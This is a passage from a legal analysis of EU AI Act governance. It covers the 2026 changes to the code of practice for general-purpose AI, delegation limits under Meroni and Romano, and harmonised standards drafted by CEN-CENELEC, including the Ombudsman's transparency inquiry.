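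The original Article 56(6) would have let the Commission go further and approve the code by implementing act, giving it "general validity" across the Union. Parliament and the Council deleted that power in July 2026. According to recital 41 of the new regulation, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, they considered formal approval unnecessary because the code has limited legal effect and does not give companies a presumption of conformity. Companies that follow the code are therefore not legally presumed to comply.

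In late 2026, the code remains voluntary, and the Commission assesses whether it is adequate and publishes the result. Articles 53 and 55 still mention an "approved" code, although since the amendment nobody can approve one in the original sense. Recital 41 indicates that developers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, and courts would presumably read "approved" to mean this.

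The deletion makes the code safer under Romano, because the experts' text can no longer be given general validity. But it also removes a control, since a committee of member states would have had a say on an implementing act approving the code. Now the Commission must take "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, but it can still decline to follow it.

If the code proves inadequate, Article 56(9) also allows the Commission to adopt binding common rules, by implementing act, on everything the code was supposed to cover.

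### Does managing systemic risk mean making policy?

The Commission's position looks secure so far. Palumbo (2025), in *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, challenges it on different grounds, asking what kind of decisions the Act leaves open. Palumbo also applies the argument to the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, which imposes similar duties on large platforms.

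Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks to public health and to "society as a whole". Palumbo objects that these terms are vague and politically contested. A developer must decide what they mean and how to weigh them against other interests, such as free expression. The Commission, as the only supervisor, then decides whether the developer has done enough. In Palumbo's view, the legislature has passed political choices to companies and to the executive.

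Palumbo's legal test combines Meroni with the case law on Article 290, which requires Parliament and the Council to settle the "essential elements" of a law themselves. The leading case is *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10, 2012), which concerned rules allowing guards patrolling the EU's sea borders to seize ships and apprehend people. The Court held that powers which interfered so seriously with fundamental rights required a decision by the legislature, which had to weigh the conflicting interests. This was true whether or not guards would actually use the powers. The shorter *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* (Palumbo, 2025) concludes that systemic-risk management "risks infringing core principles" of the Treaties.

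I think Palumbo's argument is weakest on companies. The agencies in Meroni calculated what other firms had to pay, whereas a developer that makes its model safer is carrying out its own duty. Palumbo can reply that the developer's choices affect millions of users and that the law requires it to make them, but the same is true of many open-ended duties in EU law. Palumbo acknowledges one partial precedent, the environmental assessment rules, which require attention to cultural heritage. If every duty that called for a value judgment were a delegation, much ordinary regulation would be unlawful.

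The argument is stronger against the Commission, because the Court has applied parts of Meroni to powers that the legislature gave it. Under Article 93 the Commission can require a developer to mitigate a risk after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". This condition limits the power, but the Act does not specify how much risk to society is acceptable. However, these decisions apply to particular companies, which can challenge them in court, while the case law on Article 290 mainly concerns general rules. Requiring a company to change its model is also a less serious interference than authorising guards to detain people. Palumbo accepts that the Court has not made clear how serious an interference must be before only the legislature can authorise it.

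The fallback power in Article 56(9) looks more vulnerable. Article 56(2) says the code should cover the type and nature of the systemic risks. If the code proved inadequate, the Commission could decide by implementing act which risks count as systemic, and bind every developer to its list. Parliament can veto a delegated act but not an implementing act. A list of systemic risks would arguably supplement the AI Act, which requires a delegated act under Article 290, and might settle one of the Act's essential elements. A challenge to such a list would have a much better chance than a challenge to the whole system of risk management.

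### Did the doctrine lead to this design?

The legislative record gives little support to the idea that the legislature put the AI Office inside the Commission to avoid Romano and Meroni. That motive is inferred from the outcome, though legislators had worked around both judgments in financial regulation and a cautious lawyer would have recommended this placement.

The recitals of the 2026 regulation explain why the AI Office received more power, and none of them mentions either judgment. Recital 31 refers to coherence, clarity and effectiveness, given that the Commission already supervised the underlying models. Recital 32 adds that the Commission already enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, so it makes sense for the same institution to supervise the AI inside them. These reasons concern the later expansion and do not establish why the legislature originally chose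 an office inside the Commission.

Speed is a plausible explanation for that choice. The Commission created the office by its own decision in January 2024, almost five months before the date of the AI Act. An agency would have needed a legal basis in the Act, a seat and a management board before it could start work. Money may have mattered too, since an agency has its own budget and administration, while the Commission can move staff and funds to an office within its existing structure. Even so, the 2026 recitals still call for more staff and resources.

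The preferences of member states are less clear. Governments would have controlled the management board of the independent office that Parliament proposed, which gave them a reason to support it. But they may have preferred to keep most supervision at the national level and leave the rest to the Commission. The exceptions for policing, borders and the courts fit that explanation, although recital 31 justifies them more generally by citing existing sectoral supervision.

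The doctrine probably had more influence on what nobody proposed. Even the independent office Parliament proposed had no rulemaking tasks in the official summary, and the power to amend the Act's thresholds and annexes went to the Commission, where Article 290 would place it. The legislature evidently does not regard an agency with enforcement powers as legally impossible. Article 112 requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers, and to report by August 2029 on whether the Union needs an agency to fix shortcomings in enforcement.

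## Harmonised standards for high-risk AI

The Commission holds the formal rulemaking powers in the AI Act, but private standards bodies write much of the detail for high-risk AI. High-risk systems are those the Act treats as particularly dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that ranks job applicants. Their developers' duties include managing risks, using suitable data and allowing for human oversight. Parliament and the Council stated these duties in general terms and left the procedures and tests to harmonised standards.

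The method dates from 1985, when the EU began to limit product laws to "essential requirements" and leave technical details to European standards. It works well for toys and machinery, where questions such as how much weight a hook must bear are mostly about engineering, but it is less suited to fundamental rights.

### From request to presumption of conformity

In May 2023, about a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write the standards. The first request relied on the draft Act, so the Commission replaced it in 2025 with one based on the final text.

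Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. National standards bodies appoint its experts, who work in smaller groups on subjects such as risk management. A finished draft normally goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body, and then to a formal vote of the national members.

The AI standards ran late, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened the procedure for adopting them. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a positive enquiry would allow them to skip the formal vote, and comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version of the standard. They called the measure exceptional and temporary, but it weakens the enquiry as a safeguard because companies can start relying on the first version before objections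 to it are addressed.

The Commission then assesses the standard. In a reply to the European Ombudsman dated 12 February 2026, it said its own staff, mainly in the AI Office, would do this for AI, using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. If they are satisfied, the Commission adopts a decision citing the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The citation gives the standard's number and title but not its text.

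Citation triggers the presumption of conformity under Article 40. Authorities must presume that a high-risk system built to the standard meets the Act's requirements, so far as the standard covers them. Lawyers generally regard the presumption as rebuttable, so an authority can still try to prove that the system falls short. A member state or Parliament can also object formally to a cited standard, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

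The first AI Act standard to complete this route was EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems, the internal procedures a company uses to ensure compliance. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and cited on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite. Other parts are further behind. A draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, reached the enquiry stage only in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18282*, gives the standard's publication date as January 2027.

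### The delegation objection

Article 9 of the AI Act requires developers to reduce the risks of a high-risk system, including risks to fundamental rights, until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". Deciding how much unequal treatment of job applicants is acceptable means weighing the applicants' interests against those of employers and developers. If JTC 21 decides this in a standard, private experts will have made the kind of choice that Meroni reserved for public institutions.

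Companies also have strong reasons to follow harmonised standards. The presumption of conformity saves them from having to prove compliance point by point. Under Article 43, developers of certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may assess their own systems if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, they must generally go to an outside certifier.

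The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, notes in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* that standards bodies face broader discretionary choices when fundamental rights are at stake.

Defenders of this arrangement reply that it delegates no rulemaking power. The standards are voluntary, and a developer may prove compliance another way. The Commission requests the standards and checks them before they have any legal effect. The legal requirements also stay in the Act, so an AI system can meet a standard and still be unlawful.

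### What the Court has decided about standards

The Court of Justice tested some of this reasoning in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (C-613/14), decided on 27 October 2016. A builder had bought crushed stone for a youth centre in Dublin, and the building cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The Irish Supreme Court, which had to decide whether the supplier had broken the contract, asked the Court of Justice about a harmonised standard for such stone. To answer, the Court needed jurisdiction to interpret a text written by a private body.

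The Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. It acknowledged that a manufacturer could prove compliance by other means, but said this did not remove the standard's legal effects. That seriously weakens the argument that harmonised standards lack legal effects because they are voluntary. Following a standard is optional, but it changes a company's legal position by creating a presumption of conformity.

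The rest of the reasoning supports the defenders. The Court described the standard as a necessary implementing measure, strictly governed by the essential requirements in the legislation and "initiated, managed and monitored by the Commission". It also limited the standard's legal effects by holding that the presumption, which existed to help goods move between member states, did not bind the Irish court when it decided whether the stone was good enough under the contract.

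*Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (C-588/21 P), decided by the Grand Chamber on 5 March 2024, concerned access to harmonised standards, which standards bodies sell and claim copyright in. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for four of these standards, three on toys and one on nickel, and the Commission had refused in order to protect commercial interests. The Court annulled the refusal. It held that the standards were part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them.

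Neither judgment applied Meroni or Romano. The first concerned the Court's power to interpret a standard and the second concerned access to documents, so the judges did not have to decide whether the legislature may leave such choices to private bodies. The Advocate General in *James Elliott*, Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona, however, described harmonised standards as "controlled" legislative delegation to a private body and argued that the Court should have jurisdiction over them. If that description is right, the Meroni conditions would presumably apply.

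The short-selling judgment is weaker support for delegation to CEN and CENELEC than for delegation to the securities authority. Like the scrap agencies in *Meroni*, CEN and CENELEC are private bodies that the legislature did not create. They are also not among the EU bodies and agencies whose acts can be reviewed under the Treaty, although the Court took jurisdiction in *James Elliott*.

The objection based on Romano is easier to answer. A standard has no effect under the AI Act until the European Commission cites it, and even then it obliges no one to use a particular method. Mr Romano's pension institution could likewise treat the Administrative Commission's scheme as guidance. But a cited standard creates a presumption of conformity, which goes further than guidance because it changes what an authority has to prove. A court would have to decide whether that amounts to "the force of law",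 and it could well find that it does not, because the legal force comes from the European Commission's decision to cite the standard.

### One rule in three forms

The form a rule takes can determine whether an AI system complies. Suppose a company sells software that shortlists job applicants. In tests with equally qualified candidates, it shortlists 200 of 1,000 men and 170 of 1,000 women, so the women's rate is 85% of the men's. If a hypothetical rule under Article 9 treated the residual risk of sex discrimination as acceptable only when the lower rate was at least 90% of the higher one, the software would fail, though it would pass if the drafters had set the threshold at 80%.

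The same rule could appear in a harmonised standard, in common specifications under Article 41 or in a Commission guideline under Article 96.

| Form | Author | Legal effect | Route to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Experts in JTC 21; CEN and CENELEC adopt it and the Commission cites it | Optional, but gives a presumption of conformity once cited | A national court can refer a question on its meaning; the Commission's citation decision is open to challenge |
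| Common specification | The Commission, with a committee of member states | Gives the same presumption; a developer that departs from it must justify an equivalent solution | Action for annulment, or a reference from a national court on validity or meaning |
| Guideline | The Commission, with the AI Board involved | Not binding and gives no presumption, but indicates how the Commission reads the Act | Normally no action for annulment; a national court can refer a question |

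The harmonised standard raises the hardest problem of review. Suppose a woman rejected by the software thinks even 90% is too lenient. She could sue the employer under discrimination law, and the standard would not settle that claim. Challenging the figure itself is harder. In *James Elliott*, the Court held that it can interpret a harmonised standard, but did not decide whether it can declare one invalid. She could challenge the Commission's decision to cite the standard, but to do so in the EU courts herself, she would have to show that the decision concerned her directly, which is difficult for someone who neither makes nor sells the software. Otherwise she would need a national judge willing to refer the question.

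The common specification puts more pressure on developers, but it is the easier of the first two to defend under Romano because a Treaty institution adopts it and the EU courts can review it. A challenger could still argue that the acceptable level of discrimination is an essential element of the law, which only Parliament and the Council may settle. Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt a common specification only if no suitable standard has been cited or is expected to be cited within a reasonable time, and the standards bodies have refused its request, missed the deadline or delivered an inadequate standard. A standard can be inadequate because it does too little to address fundamental rights.

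The guideline would be the quickest to issue. As in the 2021 banking case, the Court would probably examine it only if a national court asked. A developer with 85% could ignore the guideline, though it would know the AI Office's likely view of its software.

The Commission might refuse to cite the 90% rule. Under its checklist, standards bodies should not interpret legal requirements, and a percentage that defines "acceptable" does so. A percentage does meet the checklist's requirements for tests that can demonstrate compliance objectively and for wording clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. JTC 21's experts could avoid making this political choice by telling each developer to set and document its own limit, but that would leave the value judgment to the company whose product is being assessed.

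### How closely the Commission steers the drafting

The defenders' best argument is that the European Commission controls the process. According to the Commission, seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the AI Office's regulation and compliance unit. They attend plenary and working group meetings, explain what the Act means and point out problems that could later prevent citation, but they do not vote or draft. CEN and CENELEC must also report to the Commission every six months.

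In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission also decided that an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, could not serve for quality management under the Act, partly because "risk" has a fundamentally different meaning in the standard than in the Act.

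Commission officials have substantial influence even if they have no vote, because experts who want their standard cited have good reason to listen to the people who will decide whether to cite it. The rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 also shows that the Commission is willing to refuse a text over a basic concept, not just poor drafting.

Yet the Commission maintains that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content, provided the standardisation bodies follow the required procedure and the standard matches the legislation. That position works when legal and technical questions are clearly separate. They are not in the hiring example, because 80% and 90% are both technically workable and the Act does not specify either.

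The Banco Popular judgment suggests a test of whether this control is enough, because it depended on the difference between merely refusing approval and substituting one's own assessment. The Commission's power over AI standards falls somewhere between the two. It can refuse to cite a standard that uses 80%, but it cannot change the figure to 90% and cite the result. To do that, it would have to adopt a common specification and meet the conditions in Article 41. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission had no plans to adopt common specifications, although it said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It preferred to fill the gaps left by late standards with guidance.

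Closer control would therefore help satisfy Meroni, but only if the Commission took responsibility for the value judgments. Involving more officials would not achieve that alone. If an official persuades a working group to change a figure from 80% to 90%, the public sees neither the exchange nor the reasons, and a court has no separate decision to review. The Commission would take more responsibility by publishing an explanation of why it considered 90% acceptable.

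### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, had been pressing for more openness since late 2024. In questions reproduced in the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it complained that there were no minutes or lists of participants and that extensive confidentiality rules bound the experts. It took the matter to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025, and she opened inquiry 1974/2025/MIK that September.

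The group argued that *James Elliott* and *Public.Resource.Org* subjected the drafting process to rule-of-law principles, including openness. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents. It also alleged that a few large companies dominated the work.

The evidence on that last point is poor. The European Commission cited a questionnaire, launched inside JTC 21 in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But "independents" might include consultants with industry clients, and outsiders cannot check because nobody publishes the affiliations. The Commission holds no official figures. Consumer, trade union and small-business organisations take part with EU funding, and the small-business group leads the working group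 on risk management. But the Commission's June 2025 evaluation of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's standardisation law, found that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

The Commission rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to the drafting of harmonised standards. Those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude companies that make AI systems and lose their expertise. This is a fair objection to banning experts with conflicts of interest, but a much weaker objection to naming their employers.

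On access, the Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal publishes its reference. Until then, it said, the 2024 judgment does not apply, and releasing drafts or minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Anjinho was less sure. In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that the Court had taken no position on documents from the drafting stage. Her reading is more accurate, since the Court had only finished standards before it.

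Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was working to increase civil society participation. Anjinho also found that the standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions.

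The finding about substantive review supports the defenders' claim that the Commission does more than rubber-stamp the texts, but it does not settle whether the delegation is lawful. The inquiry examined how the Commission supervises the process, and the summary mentions neither Meroni nor Romano. An Ombudsman can criticise poor administration but cannot rule that the legislature gave a private body too much discretion.

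Disputes over finished standards have also continued. One request for access, made in May 2024, less than three months after the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment, still required an internal appeal that November, according to the Commission's answer (European Commission, 2025). The Commission has few grounds left to refuse access to EN 18286, because by its own argument the text became part of EU law when it was cited in October 2026. Under the same argument, the minutes would stay closed, including any record of why the experts chose one requirement over another.
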